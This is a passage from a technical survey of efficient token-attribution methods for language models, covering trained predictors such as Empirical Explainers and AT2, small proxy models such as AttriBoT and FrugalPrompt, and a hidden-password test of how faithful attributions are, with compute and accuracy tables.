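Jacobian Scopes save less computation when you want a separate map for each output token. Every output position has its own y, so a 100-token response takes 100 backward passes. The maps also can't be added to give a map for the whole response, because the length of a sum of vectors is not generally the sum of their lengths.

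All these methods need the model's weights, so they don't work through an ordinary API. They also need software that can compute gradients for the model. Shilpika and colleagues used Inseq, a library of attribution methods, and left two OLMo models out of their comparison because Inseq did not support them.

A backward pass also needs intermediate results from every layer, which a forward pass alone can discard. The extra memory can be small. On SQuAD with Llama-3.1-8B, Jantsch and colleagues measured a peak of 17.5 GB for LTP, against 15.6 GB for a method that uses only forward passes. But it grows with prompt length. In a model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads, storing every attention weight for a 10,000-token prompt would take about 205 GB at two bytes each. Software can avoid storing them by recomputing the weights during the backward pass, but this takes more time.

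## Training a predictor once and reusing it

Methods based on one gradient still need a backward pass for every new prompt. Amortisation moves most of the computation into a one-time training stage. Researchers run a compute-intensive attribution method on a set of texts, train a predictor on the results, and then use the predictor on new texts. The predictor can learn to approximate integrated gradients (IG) or the measured effects of removing tokens.

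### Empirical Explainers

To save energy, Schwarzenberg, Feldhus and Möller (2021), in *Efficient Explanations from Empirical Explainers*, trained networks to output IG scores directly. By their count, training a classifier on 100,000 texts for 10 epochs takes a million forward and a million backward passes, and explaining 50,000 texts with 20-step IG takes the same number.

An Empirical Explainer starts as a copy of the classifier it explains, with a new final layer that has one output per token position. It reads the same tokens as the classifier and predicts each token's score for the winning label. In its general form, the training objective is to minimise the average over all texts of

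α × D(E(x), e(x)) + β × C(e) / C(E),

where E(x) is the expensive method's list of scores for text x, e(x) is the predicted list, D measures the difference between them, and C is the computation each method takes. The weights α and β add up to 1. In practice, Schwarzenberg and colleagues built the predictor to take a single forward pass and then minimised only the mean squared error between e(x) and E(x).

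They trained two predictors of IG and two of Shapley values, which average the effect of adding each token over many random orders. They then compared each predictor with the method it predicts, run with fewer steps for IG or fewer orders for Shapley values. The last column shows how many steps or orders the method needed to get closer to the full scores than the predictor did.

| Classifier and task | Scores predicted | Training texts | Steps or orders in the full scores | Steps or orders needed to beat the predictor |
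|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | IG | 25,000 | 20 | 6 |
| RoBERTa, news topics | IG | 108,000 | 25 | 18 |
| XLNet, entailment | Shapley values | about 100,000 | 20 | 11 |
| ELECTRA, paraphrases | Shapley values | about 50,000 | 20 | more than 19 |

The predictor replaces 40 or 50 passes of IG (counting forward and backward passes separately) with one forward pass. On the film-review classifier, however, six steps of IG were more accurate than the predictor. IG converges quickly on that classifier, so both errors were small.

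Mean squared error doesn't show whether the predictor ranks tokens in the same order as IG, and Schwarzenberg and colleagues report no correlations. In one positive review they show, the predictor followed IG in giving little weight to "favorites" and "irritated" and a lot to "It's overall pretty good". In another, it gave "tormented" a strongly negative score, although IG did not highlight the word. Schwarzenberg and colleagues suspect that the predictor learns general expectations about words, which sometimes outweigh the context. Comparing the predictor with a table of each word's average IG score in the training texts would have shown how much the network gains from reading the rest of the text.

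The predictors were also tested only on the kind of text they were trained on, and each one explains a single classifier.

### Training on noisy scores

Computing the training scores is often the largest expense. Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, found that rough estimates are good enough if their errors cancel on average. Suppose a token's true score is 2, but a quick estimate gives 0 half the time and 4 the other half. A prediction p then has an average squared error of

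(p² + (p − 4)²) / 2 = (p − 2)² + 4,

which is smallest at p = 2, the true score. The noise adds 4 to the error of every prediction without changing which one is best. A consistent error does change it: if the estimates average 3, the predictor learns 3.

Covert and colleagues tested this on images divided into 196 patches. They estimated Shapley values with KernelSHAP, which runs the model on random subsets of the patches and fits a linear model to the results. The predictor was much more accurate than the estimates it was trained on. Its error was similar to that of KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples per image, about ten times as many as the training estimates used. With equal total computation, including training, the predictor was more accurate than KernelSHAP run separately on each image, even for only 250 images. Training on estimates from a biased method gave poor results, as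 the theory predicts.

Covert and colleagues' result suggests a way to train an Empirical Explainer with less compute, though they did not test text or IG. IG with evenly spaced steps has a consistent error. For the toy function F = ab, 20 steps give each token 0.525 instead of 0.5, and a predictor would learn the 0.525. A single gradient at a random point on the path, multiplied by the distance from the baseline input, is much noisier, but its average is exactly the IG score. Labelling 25,000 reviews this way would take 25,000 forward and 25,000 backward passes instead of 500,000 of each. The noise might still be too large, especially for models whose gradients become very large near the baseline.

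Later predictors mostly estimate Shapley values. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) trains a BERT-based predictor for text classifiers on precomputed Shapley values, again with mean squared error. In *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to models that read both images and text. Their predictor, Seq2SHAP, reads the vectors from the model's middle layer, so it can use what the model has already computed about the input. It takes 0.13 seconds per input, compared with 23.37 seconds for KernelSHAP with 1,500 samples.

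Seq2SHAP's outputs correlate closely with KernelSHAP's (Pearson 0.989 and 0.991 on two datasets) on a single number per input, which measures how far the model relies on the text instead of the image. This number is computed from the average score of the text tokens and the average score of the image regions, so errors on individual tokens can cancel. If two text tokens have true scores of 1 and 3 and the predictor gives them 3 and 1, the average is still right. Part of the training also rewarded Seq2SHAP for getting this number right.

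Seq2SHAP adds the same amount to every predicted score so that the total matches the change in the model's output. An Empirical Explainer for IG could restore completeness in the same way, using the classifier's output on the real input and on the baseline input. A large gap between the total and the change in output before the correction would also show, with little extra compute, that at least some of the predicted scores are wrong.

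### Detecting bad predictions

A predictor with a low average error can still fail badly on particular texts. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) gives the example of a restaurant review that a classifier labelled negative. Sampled Shapley values highlighted "not amazing", but the predictor missed that phrase and highlighted "Better than".

Two methods have been tested for finding texts where the predictor is unreliable. One trains 20 predictors from different random starts and measures how much their scores vary. The other trains another network to estimate the predictor's error. On restaurant reviews, the mean squared error was below 0.07 for the half of the texts whose predictions were judged most reliable, against 0.11 for all texts. On a dataset of toxic and harmless statements, it was below 0.007 for the most reliable half, against 0.032 for all texts.

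For the remaining texts, Monteiro Paes and colleagues compute new Shapley estimates and average them with the predicted scores, choosing the weights on a separate set of texts. Sampling 12 random orders takes 12 runs per token plus one, or 1,201 runs for a 100-token text. Doing this for a fifth of such texts would raise the average from one run per text to about 240. If a classifier's gradients are available, 50-step IG could explain it with less computation.

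### Why averaged attention is unreliable

AT2 (Attribution with Attention) uses the attention weights that the language model already computes, so it needs no second network. The simplest way to get one score per token is to average these weights over all heads and layers. In the ContextCite tests, this averaging worked well for Llama-3-8B but badly for Phi-3-mini.

Averaging treats every head as equally informative. Cohen-Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a report of an American football game, about which Phi-3.5-mini generates the statement that a kicker made field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 gives high weights to exactly those three numbers in the report, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attend to apparently unrelated words.

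The invented numbers below show how other heads can obscure a useful one. One head attends to the relevant number, while nine others put most of their weight on the first token, as happens with an attention sink.

| Token | Useful head | Each of the nine other heads | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| "21" | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.115 |
| "Texans" | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.065 |

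The average ranks the first token far above "21". A weighted sum that relied only on the useful head would rank "21" first.

### How AT2 learns its coefficients

AT2 learns one coefficient θ for each attention head. Let aₗₕ(i, j) be the weight that head h in layer l gives to prompt token i when the model generates response token j. For a source s, which can be a token, a sentence or a passage, AT2 adds up the weights on its tokens and averages over the response Y:

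Aₗₕ(s) = (1/|Y|) × Σⱼ Σᵢ aₗₕ(i, j), for i in s and j in Y.

The score of the source is then

score(s) = Σₗ Σₕ θₗₕ × Aₗₕ(s).

If all the coefficients are equal, this is plain averaging. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so AT2 has only 1,024 numbers to learn for it. Training works as follows:

1. Collect 2,000 prompts and the model's response to each.
2. Hide each source token with probability 1/2, by blocking attention to it in every layer, and record the probability p of a sentence from the original response. Repeat this 32 times per prompt with different random choices.
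3. Convert each p to log(p / (1 − p)), as ContextCite does.
4. For each trial, add up the scores of the tokens that remain visible. This sum is AT2's prediction.
5. Starting from equal coefficients, adjust them to increase the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the recorded values, averaged over the prompts.

ContextCite fits a new linear model for every prompt, whereas AT2 uses the same coefficients for all prompts. AT2 is trained to maximize Pearson correlation, which ignores scale, so its scores have no natural unit and don't satisfy completeness.

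The learned coefficients may help explain why averaging works better for some models. For Phi-3.5-mini, the large coefficients are mostly in the middle layers, so an average includes many layers of little use. For Llama-3.1-8B, they are spread more evenly.

### Results on three models

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on two tasks. In the first, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini summarised news articles and answered questions from a supplied context, and the researchers attributed each sentence of the response to that context. In the second, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, responded to reading and opinion questions, and the sources included the model's own reasoning. The researchers used 400 test examples from each of the six datasets.

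The evaluation compared AT2 with average attention, the size of a single gradient, and ContextCite's procedure with 32, 64, 128 and 256 ablations per prompt. It scored each method by the top-5 drop and the linear datamodeling score (LDS). AT2 consistently beat average attention and the gradient on all three models. It performed about as well as ContextCite's procedure with many ablations, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did very poorly.

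AT2 did about as well when trained on a general collection of instructions as when trained on examples of the task itself. Coefficients learned with single tokens as sources also worked when the sources were sentences.

The LDS favours AT2 over average attention and the gradient because AT2 is trained to do almost exactly what the LDS measures, which is to predict the effects of random ablations. The top-5 drop is a fairer test, since AT2 is never trained on removing only the five most important sources. The gradient method was also a weak version because it summed the absolute values of the gradient's entries, so it could not distinguish tokens that raised the response's probability from those that lowered it. The comparison did not include gradient times input, which keeps the sign.

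AT2 is also limited because it relies on attention weights, and the weights at a given position are fixed before the model picks its next token. If "cat" has a probability of 0.5 and "dog" has 0.4, the model probably attends to tokens relevant to both, and AT2 gives the same scores whichever word comes next. For longer responses, the scores do depend on the output, because each generated word affects the attention weights at later positions.

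### Removing passages to improve answers

HotpotQA gives a model several passages for each question, only two of which are relevant. Models answer better when they see just those two. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used AT2 to score the passages after a first answer, kept the highest-scoring ones, and had the model answer again. Across 4,000 questions, this improved the answers more than choosing passages with average attention or with 32 ablations did.

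AT2 had an advantage here because Cohen-Wang and colleagues used coefficients trained on HotpotQA. If an irrelevant passage caused a wrong first answer, a faithful attribution method would score that passage highly and the procedure would keep it for the second attempt, which could preserve the error.

### How many attributions repay the training

A predictor saves computation only if people use it often enough. The break-even number of attributions is

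n = training cost / (cost of one expensive attribution − cost of one prediction).

AT2's training takes 2,000 × 32 = 64,000 forward passes, not counting the original responses. After that, one attribution takes less than half as long as a forward pass on Llama-3.1-8B, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights. In the table, an AT2 attribution counts as half a forward pass and a backward pass counts as two.

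| Alternative to AT2 | Forward passes per attribution | Attributions needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient | 3 | 25,600 |
| 32 ablations | 32 | about 2,030 |
| IG with 50 steps | 150 | about 430 |
| 256 ablations | 256 | about 250 |

These figures apply to text that the model has just generated. For a response from elsewhere, AT2 first needs one forward pass to obtain the model's internal vectors. Cohen-Wang's software package, *AT2*, includes trained coefficients for a few popular models, so using them saves computation from the first prompt.

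For Empirical Explainers, the break-even point comes later. Computing IG scores for 22,500 training reviews took 6.4 hours, and training the predictor took up to 4 more. Each new review took 1.05 seconds with IG and 0.017 with the predictor, so the predictor breaks even after about 36,000 reviews. If the training scores come from the method being replaced, at the same settings, the break-even number is always larger than the number of training texts, because computing each training score takes as long as computing an attribution the predictor later replaces.

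The comparison with 20-step IG also favors the predictor, because IG gave more accurate scores with six steps than with 20. Compared with six-step IG, the predictor would have to score more than 120,000 reviews before it saved computation overall.

The method used for comparison matters just as much for images. *Learn to Rank* (2026) describes a predictor of image attributions that takes about 4.5 hours to train on four graphics cards. Including training, the paper reports that the predictor saves time overall after 1,190 attributions compared with the slowest of three alternatives, and after 19,190 compared with the fastest. Adding three refinement steps to each prediction raises the number for the fastest to 51,760.

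### What a predictor inherits from its training scores

Schwarzenberg and colleagues acknowledge that an Empirical Explainer cannot be more faithful than the method it imitates. Covert and colleagues' results qualify this, because a predictor can average out random errors in its training scores. The predictor will still reproduce IG's systematic errors, such as any tendency to overrate the first tokens of a prompt.

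AT2 learns instead from ablations, which have different faults. If a linear model is fitted to the outputs for every possible combination of visible tokens, each token's weight is the average effect of adding it, taken over all combinations of the other tokens. The table compares these weights with IG and single removals for toy functions that equal 0 or 1.

| When the output is 1 | IG score of each token | Effect of removing one token | Linear fit to random ablations |
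|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two tokens are present | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| At least one of two tokens is present | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| All of five tokens are present | 0.2 | 1 | 0.0625 |
| At least one of five tokens is present | 0.2 | 0 | 0.0625 |

When an answer depends on two tokens, random ablations give the same scores as IG and detect duplicated facts that removing one token at a time misses. When it depends on five, the scores are much smaller than IG's. If a prompt states a fact five times, a random ablation removes all five copies only once in 32 trials, so the training data contain little evidence that the fact matters. The same happens when an answer needs five separate tokens, because random ablations rarely keep all five.

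Hiding half the tokens also leaves badly fragmented text. AT2's coefficients therefore partly reflect how the model processes fragments, which may differ from how it processes an intact prompt.

A predictor can also be trained on human judgement. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) trained a 417-parameter network to predict which words people would mark as the reason for a label, using the attention weights of BERT's last layer. On film reviews, the network's overlap with human markings was 0.398, where 1 is perfect, against 0.350 for the best of thirteen other methods, including IG and averaged attention. The other methods had to select a fixed number of words per text, while the network could vary the number. More importantly, training on human markings favours plausible explanations. If BERT relies on a word that people consider irrelevant, the network learns to leave it out.

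Whether AT2 is more faithful than IG is still unknown, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues did not include IG in their removal tests. Mean attention usually beat IG in Jantsch and colleagues' removal tests, and AT2 consistently beat average attention. AT2 would therefore probably also beat IG in many removal tests, but the two studies used different models, datasets and ways of averaging attention. The other paper on amortised text attribution, by Schwarzenberg and colleagues, measured agreement with IG but did not test the effects of removing tokens.

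## Using a smaller model's attributions

A trained predictor such as AT2 works only for the model it was built for. Another way to save computation is to calculate attributions on an existing smaller model and treat them as the larger model's. A forward pass takes computation roughly proportional to the model's number of parameters. Running a 1-billion-parameter model 40 times, with a different sentence removed each time, therefore takes less computation than a single forward pass on a 70-billion-parameter model. Any language model can compute the probability of a given text, so the small model can be used to attribute a response that the larger model wrote, even if the larger model is available only through an API.

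Using a smaller model's attributions works only if both models rely on the same parts of the text. Watchful's experiment is weak evidence that they might, because ada-002's embeddings matched GPT-2's integrated gradients scores better than GPT-2's own embeddings did. But two models can give the same answer for different reasons. For example, removing a fact from the prompt may not affect the answer of a large model that learned the fact in training, but may change the answer of a small model that didn't.

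### How AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out scores

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, used small models to estimate leave-one-out scores, which come from ablation of one piece of the context at a time. For a question Q, a context C and a response R, the score of a sentence or paragraph sᵢ is

τᵢ = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without sᵢ).

AttriBoT combines four ways of reducing the computation:

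- **Caching.** Two prompts that start the same way produce the same internal vectors up to the point where they differ. AttriBoT stores the vectors that attention uses and recomputes only those after the removed sentence. The scores stay the same apart from rounding errors.
- **Hierarchical attribution.** AttriBoT first removes whole paragraphs and keeps the few with the highest scores. It then removes single sentences from a shortened context made up of those paragraphs.
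- **Proxy model.** A smaller model computes the probability of the large model's response with and without each sentence.
- **Proxy pruning.** The smaller model scores every sentence, and the large model rescores only the highest, again in a shortened context.

The table applies the paper's compute formulas to a context of 40 sentences in 10 paragraphs, with 30 tokens per sentence. The formulas leave out the question, the response and the run on the intact context.

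| Method | Tokens processed by the 70B model | Tokens processed by the small model | Reduction in computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact leave-one-out | 46,800 | 0 | – |
| Caching | 23,400 | 0 | 2 times |
| Hierarchical, keeping 2 paragraphs | 12,480 | 0 | 3.75 times |
| Pruning to 10 sentences with an 8B model | 2,700 | 46,800 | 5.8 times |
| 8B proxy | 0 | 46,800 | 8.75 times |
| 1B proxy | 0 | 46,800 | 70 times |
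| 1B proxy, hierarchical, with caching | 0 | 6,240 | 525 times |

Measured savings were smaller. Caching alone gave a speed-up of about 1.6 times, and the fastest combinations gave one of more than 300 times. With those combinations, explaining a response took about a thirtieth as long as generating it.

### How closely the scores match

The target models were Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. Their proxies came from the same families and were as small as 1 billion parameters for Llama and 0.5 billion for Qwen. The models answered about 1,000 questions from each of three datasets.

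| Dataset | Context | Pieces scored | Average number of pieces | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Wikipedia article | Sentences | 50 | 1,592 |
| HotpotQA | Paragraphs from several articles | Sentences | 41 | 1,249 |
| QASPER | Research paper | Paragraphs | 38 | 4,116 |

On HotpotQA, the 8B model's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.94 with those of Llama 70B, and the 1B model's had 0.88. A paragraph's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores, which also supports the hierarchical step.

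Most sentences have almost no effect on an answer, so a few large scores can dominate these correlations. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel therefore also tested whether each method found the few sentences that mattered. They used a statistical test to pick out the sentences with unusually high leave-one-out scores on the target model, then used mean average precision to measure how near the top each method ranked them. If a question has two such sentences and a method ranks them first and fourth, the average precision for that question is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. Mean average precision is the mean of these values over all questions.

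The comparison methods were attention weights summed over all heads and layers, the gradient norm, ContextCite, and the similarity between each sentence's embedding and the response's. With Llama 70B as the target, AttriBoT gave the best trade-off between speed and fidelity on all three datasets, and it matched ContextCite's fidelity with orders of magnitude less computation. Some versions were even faster than the embedding method, which runs only a small model. Fidelity fell as the proxy got smaller, but even the smallest proxies beat many methods that took far more computation. With Qwen 72B as the target, however, attention's mean average precision was about 10 points higher than with Llama, and AttriBoT did not improve on it with the same amount of computation.

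This comparison favours AttriBoT because the reference scores are leave-one-out scores. ContextCite computes its scores from many random deletions, so it can give credit to both copies of a duplicated fact. This comparison would count that as an error, because leave-one-out can give both copies a score of zero.

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel didn't test integrated gradients (IG), and scored sentences and paragraphs instead of tokens. Removing each token in turn from a 1,249-token HotpotQA context on a 1B model would take about as much computation as 18 forward passes on the 70B model, compared with about 150 for IG with 50 steps on the 70B model. However, the small model's scores might match the 70B model's less well for single tokens than for sentences and paragraphs.

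Proxies from another model family, such as Mistral 7B and Qwen 7B for Llama 70B, also worked, though somewhat less well. Models with different training data must therefore share some of what a proxy detects.

HotpotQA also records which sentences people consider necessary for each answer. At a 300-fold speed-up, AttriBoT's agreement with these human choices was only 10 per cent lower than exact leave-one-out's. Its agreement with the target model's scores fell further. So a small model may be better at finding text that supports an answer than at finding the text that a particular large model used.

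Like leave-one-out, AttriBoT can also miss the importance of facts that are repeated in the context, so the AttriBoT paper recommends removing duplicates first. Differences in knowledge between the small and large models are harder to remove. Trinh and colleagues used AttriBoT's leave-one-out score to decide whether an answer came from a passage or from the model's training. Their rule credits a passage if it accounts for at least an average share of the positive removal effects. A small proxy that lacks the large model's knowledge could credit a passage that the large model did not need.

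### Whether models of different sizes use the same text

Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) provide the broadest evidence that models respond to the same tokens, in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*. They used gradients to measure how much each token in a document influences a model's predictions at later positions. Across 16 models from six families, each model's scores correlated with the consensus of the others at 0.77 on average. Attention gave a similar result for 67 models. Each model's correlation with the consensus was 0.87 on the same document but only 0.02 on a different one, after correction for position.

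Maiorca and colleagues also prove that two smooth models with very similar next-token predictions must have similar gradients. In one dimension, if two functions differ by at most δ everywhere within a distance r of the input, and neither has a second derivative larger than M, their slopes at the input differ by at most 2δ/r + Mr. The predictions must be similar on nearby inputs as well as on the prompt itself, so agreement on one answer is not enough. The experiments also combine a token's influence on many predictions, and this total could be similar for two models even if the token's influence on a single answer differs.

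Agreement on single words can be much lower. Rai, Kothari and colleagues (2025), in *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent*, fine-tuned three sizes of Llama 2 to recognise paraphrases and judge whether one sentence follows from another. On paraphrases, the 7B, 13B and 70B models had accuracies of 89.0, 89.1 and 92.3 per cent. But the words that LIME and SHAP (a method based on Shapley values) ranked highest generally overlapped little between sizes. Random sampling in these methods also lowers the overlap, and separate fine-tuning may have made the models differ more. The result is compatible with AttriBoT's high correlations, because two models can rely on the same sentence but on different words within it.

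Scores also differ when the models behave differently. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined cases where Qwen3 0.6B failed to follow an instruction. The instruction's scores shifted against the wrong token when a larger Qwen3 model corrected the error, but were nearly the same at every size when the larger model repeated it. In one maths problem from *Learning to Focus* (2025), a 1B Llama model's gradients were spread more widely over the text than a 70B model's, which were concentrated on the key fact.

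In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) check a proxy before using it by comparing its explanations with the target model's own on up to 50 inputs. The proxy's explanations must be at least 90 per cent as accurate as the target's. They then use the proxy only for inputs where both models give the same answer, and run the more expensive method on the target model for the rest.

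Accuracy here means how often an explanation correctly predicts the target's label on altered versions of the text. On sentences from film reviews, LIME explanations from Qwen 2.5 models predicted GPT-4o's labels with 26 per cent accuracy for the 0.5B model, 81 per cent for the 1.5B and 89 per cent for the 7B. Guessing between two labels would give 50 per cent. The 0.5B model's explanations predicted its own labels 99 per cent of the time, which suggests it gave almost every sentence the same label. So the smallest model in a family can be useless for one task, even though AttriBoT's smallest proxies worked for another.

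How closely the smaller model's behaviour matches the larger model's seems to matter less when the aim is to find supporting evidence. In *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) used gradients from models with 2 to 3 billion parameters to trace the actions of a GPT-4.1 agent back to earlier steps. In a further test with a Qwen3.5-9B agent, some models that seldom reproduced the agent's actions found the right step more reliably than Qwen3.5-9B itself. But people and another AI model had chosen the right steps by reading the record, so the test measured whether a step justified the action, not whether removing it would have changed what the agent did.

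### FrugalPrompt

*FrugalPrompt* (Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025) uses a much smaller model, a BERT with 110 million parameters, to decide which tokens of a prompt a large model should receive. BERT scores every token, and FrugalPrompt keeps the top 80, 60 or 50 per cent in their original order. In the paper's example, "The movie was good, and I liked it very much" becomes "movie good liked much".

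The scores come either from DecompX, which gives each token a signed contribution to a label, or from an earlier method, GlobEnc. In each layer, GlobEnc measures the length of the vector that each token contributes to each position. It then multiplies the layers' tables of lengths together to trace the final vectors back to the input. Its scores are never negative and do not depend on a label.

The large models were Llama 3 8B and 70B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. With GlobEnc and 80 per cent of the tokens kept, accuracy fell by less than one point for every model on film reviews, by at most 2.6 points on common-sense questions, and by 24 to 29 points on school maths problems. The falls on maths were smaller with DecompX, at 10 to 13 points.

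Raiyan and colleagues also tested keeping random tokens and keeping the lowest-scored tokens, using one large model for each task. The table shows accuracy, except for news summaries, where it shows ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary.

| Task, model and full-prompt score | Share kept | GlobEnc, highest | Random | GlobEnc, lowest | DecompX, highest | Random | DecompX, lowest |
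|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, o3-mini, 0.957 | 80% | 0.956 | 0.951 | 0.914 | 0.842 | 0.942 | 0.857 |
| | 60% | 0.941 | 0.893 | 0.760 | 0.727 | 0.901 | 0.755 |
| | 50% | 0.932 | 0.886 | 0.626 | 0.641 | 0.893 | 0.696 |
| Common sense, Gemini, 0.880 | 80% | 0.879 | 0.850 | 0.764 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.809 |
| | 60% | 0.846 | 0.761 | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.779 | 0.714 |
| | 50% | 0.827 | 0.713 | 0.625 | 0.774 | 0.734 | 0.670 |
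| Summaries, GPT-3.5, 0.282 | 80% | 0.176 | 0.261 | 0.234 | 0.268 | 0.259 | 0.247 |
| | 60% | 0.172 | 0.240 | 0.139 | 0.253 | 0.237 | 0.208 |
| | 50% | 0.170 | 0.223 | 0.084 | 0.241 | 0.223 | 0.192 |
| Maths, o3-mini, 0.961 | 80% | 0.724 | 0.373 | 0.040 | 0.850 | 0.381 | 0.045 |
| | 60% | 0.462 | 0.103 | 0.028 | 0.679 | 0.114 | 0.021 |
| | 50% | 0.332 | 0.058 | 0.014 | 0.533 | 0.011 | 0.014 |

On film reviews, o3-mini was right 89 per cent of the time when given a random half of the tokens. Choosing the tokens with GlobEnc raised its accuracy by less than five percentage points, so most of the accuracy came from redundancy in the reviews.

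On the same task, the half of the words that DecompX scored highest gave an accuracy of 0.641, lower than both a random half and the half it scored lowest. This could be because the scores measured support for a fixed label, such as "positive". The highest-scored words would then make every review look positive and the lowest-scored words would make every review look negative, while a random half would stay balanced. Checking whether the errors all go in one direction would test this.

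GlobEnc also did worse than random on summaries with GPT-3.5. Most of the drop in score had already occurred at 80 per cent, and removing more tokens hardly changed the score, so something other than the loss of important words probably caused the drop.

The strongest evidence that the scores carry information comes from maths. Word problems seldom repeat their numbers, so removing a number can make a problem unsolvable. Given half the tokens, o3-mini solved 53 per cent of the problems when the tokens were chosen by DecompX and 1 per cent when they were chosen at random. A simpler rule that kept all the numbers and nouns might do as well, but Raiyan and colleagues did not test one.

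They suggest that the models did well on shortened reviews and questions because they had seen the test data in training. Redundancy in the text would have the same effect. Repeating the experiment with reviews written after the models' training would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Why a working short prompt is weak evidence

AttriBoT's tests compare a small model's scores with the effect of removing each sentence from the large model's input. FrugalPrompt's tests show only that the large model can still do the task with the tokens that remain. For the toy function F = a + b − ab, keeping either token preserves the output, so success with a alone does not show whether the model was using a, b or both in the full prompt. The same limitation applies to pruning passages with AT2.

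Raiyan and colleagues offer a theoretical bound on the harm from deleting a set D of q tokens:

harm(D) ≤ C × Σ sᵢ + (γ/2) × q(q − 1),

where the sum runs over the scores sᵢ of the deleted tokens, C is a constant for the task, and γ limits how much deleting one token can increase the harm from deleting another. But the proof assumes that deleting any single token does harm of at most C × sᵢ. That assumption already links BERT's scores to the large model's behaviour, which is the link that needs evidence. If BERT gives a token a score of zero, the assumption implies that the large model never needs it. The second term also grows quickly: for 100 deleted tokens it is 4,950γ.

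A shortening test is more informative when it includes the large model's own scores. Liu, Yu and colleagues removed worked examples from GPT-4o's prompts until its performance fell to 90 per cent of the original. On average across eight tasks, they could remove 46 per cent of the examples at random, 55 per cent using a small Qwen model's scores and 60 per cent using GPT-4o's own. The paper reports that the small model achieved 91.7 per cent of the result from GPT-4o's scores, but random deletion achieved 76 per cent by the same calculation. The small model's improvement over random deletion was about two thirds of the improvement from GPT-4o's own scores.

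## Tests in which the relevant text is known

Researchers can write prompts in which only certain words could determine the answer, then check whether a method gives those words most of the score. Small tests of this kind used key words for the ZIP score and BLiMP sentences for NormXLogit. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran a larger test by hiding a password in up to 10,000 tokens of irrelevant text.

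### The hidden password

Each prompt starts with a system prompt that tells the model to answer briefly, followed by a long irrelevant passage, such as an essay about a weekend on an island off the coast of Maine. The passage contains the sentence "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'". The prompt ends with a question asking for the password. Because "Hagazin" is an invented name, the model can't have learned the answer in training.

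Zhang and colleagues first checked that the model answered correctly, then used each method to attribute the output "Yin" to the prompt's tokens. They scaled each method's scores to add up to 1 and measured the hit ratio, the share that falls on the system prompt, the password sentence and the question. They averaged this ratio over prompts with the password placed from 10 to 90 per cent of the way through the passage.

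The main experiments used Llama-2-7B with 500 to 4,000 tokens of context. Besides the gradient norm, gradient times input and AT2, which learns a coefficient for each attention head, they covered four other methods:

- **Attention rollout** multiplies the attention tables of successive layers to trace the output back to the input.
- **TokenSHAP** estimates Shapley values by running the model on random subsets of tokens.
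- **TDD** applies the model's output layer to its internal vectors, much as NormXLogit does.
- **AtMan** changes the attention paid to each token and measures the effect on the output.

The table gives hit ratios in per cent. The last two columns are for Mistral-7B, which accepts longer prompts. The first row is for a method that gives every token the same score. Attention Bias Optimization (ABO) is Zhang and colleagues' own method.

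| Method | Llama, 1,000 tokens | Llama, 2,000 | Llama, 3,000 | Llama, 4,000 | Mistral, 1,000 | Mistral, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.50 | 3.75 | 2.50 | 1.88 | 7.20 | 0.72 |
| Gradient norm | 11.49 | 8.21 | 4.44 | 2.28 | 10.22 | 1.17 |
| Gradient times input | 12.20 | 4.44 | 3.49 | 1.68 | 13.58 | 1.81 |
| TDD | 15.57 | 10.83 | 7.29 | 3.37 | 13.28 | 4.39 |
| TokenSHAP | 17.73 | 14.82 | 9.91 | 5.24 | 15.54 | 3.73 |
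| AtMan | 19.94 | 16.69 | 12.67 | 4.34 | 20.22 | 3.12 |
| AT2 | 21.15 | 18.27 | 12.28 | 6.62 | 20.43 | 5.59 |
| ABO | 41.75 | 31.72 | 25.54 | 18.83 | 45.34 | 15.43 |

Even in the shortest prompts, every existing method assigned more than half of its total score to irrelevant text. The share grew with prompt length, and at 4,000 tokens gradient times input did slightly worse than scoring all the text equally. At 10,000 tokens on Mistral, each existing method assigned between 94 and 99 per cent of its total to irrelevant text. On a 1,000-token prompt, AT2 gave much of its score to punctuation and common words such as "the". Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing methods treat the structure of attention as causal influence, and that the error grows with the amount of irrelevant text.

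### Why long texts lower the hit ratio

Much of the fall comes from adding up many small scores. Suppose 75 relevant tokens each score 10 and every other token scores 1. In a 1,000-token prompt, the relevant tokens account for 750 of 1,675, a hit ratio of 45 per cent. In a 10,000-token prompt, they account for 750 of 10,675, or 7 per cent. Every relevant token ranks above every irrelevant one in both prompts.

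One can remove this effect by comparing averages. If a prompt has N tokens, k of them relevant, and the hit ratio is H, then

average relevant score / average irrelevant score = [H / (1 − H)] × [(N − k) / k].

The hit ratio in the equal-scores row is k/N, so k is about 75 for Llama and 72 for Mistral. The table shows the results of applying the formula to the published hit ratios.

| Method | Llama, 1,000 tokens | Llama, 4,000 | Mistral, 1,000 | Mistral, 10,000 |
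|---|---|---|---|---|
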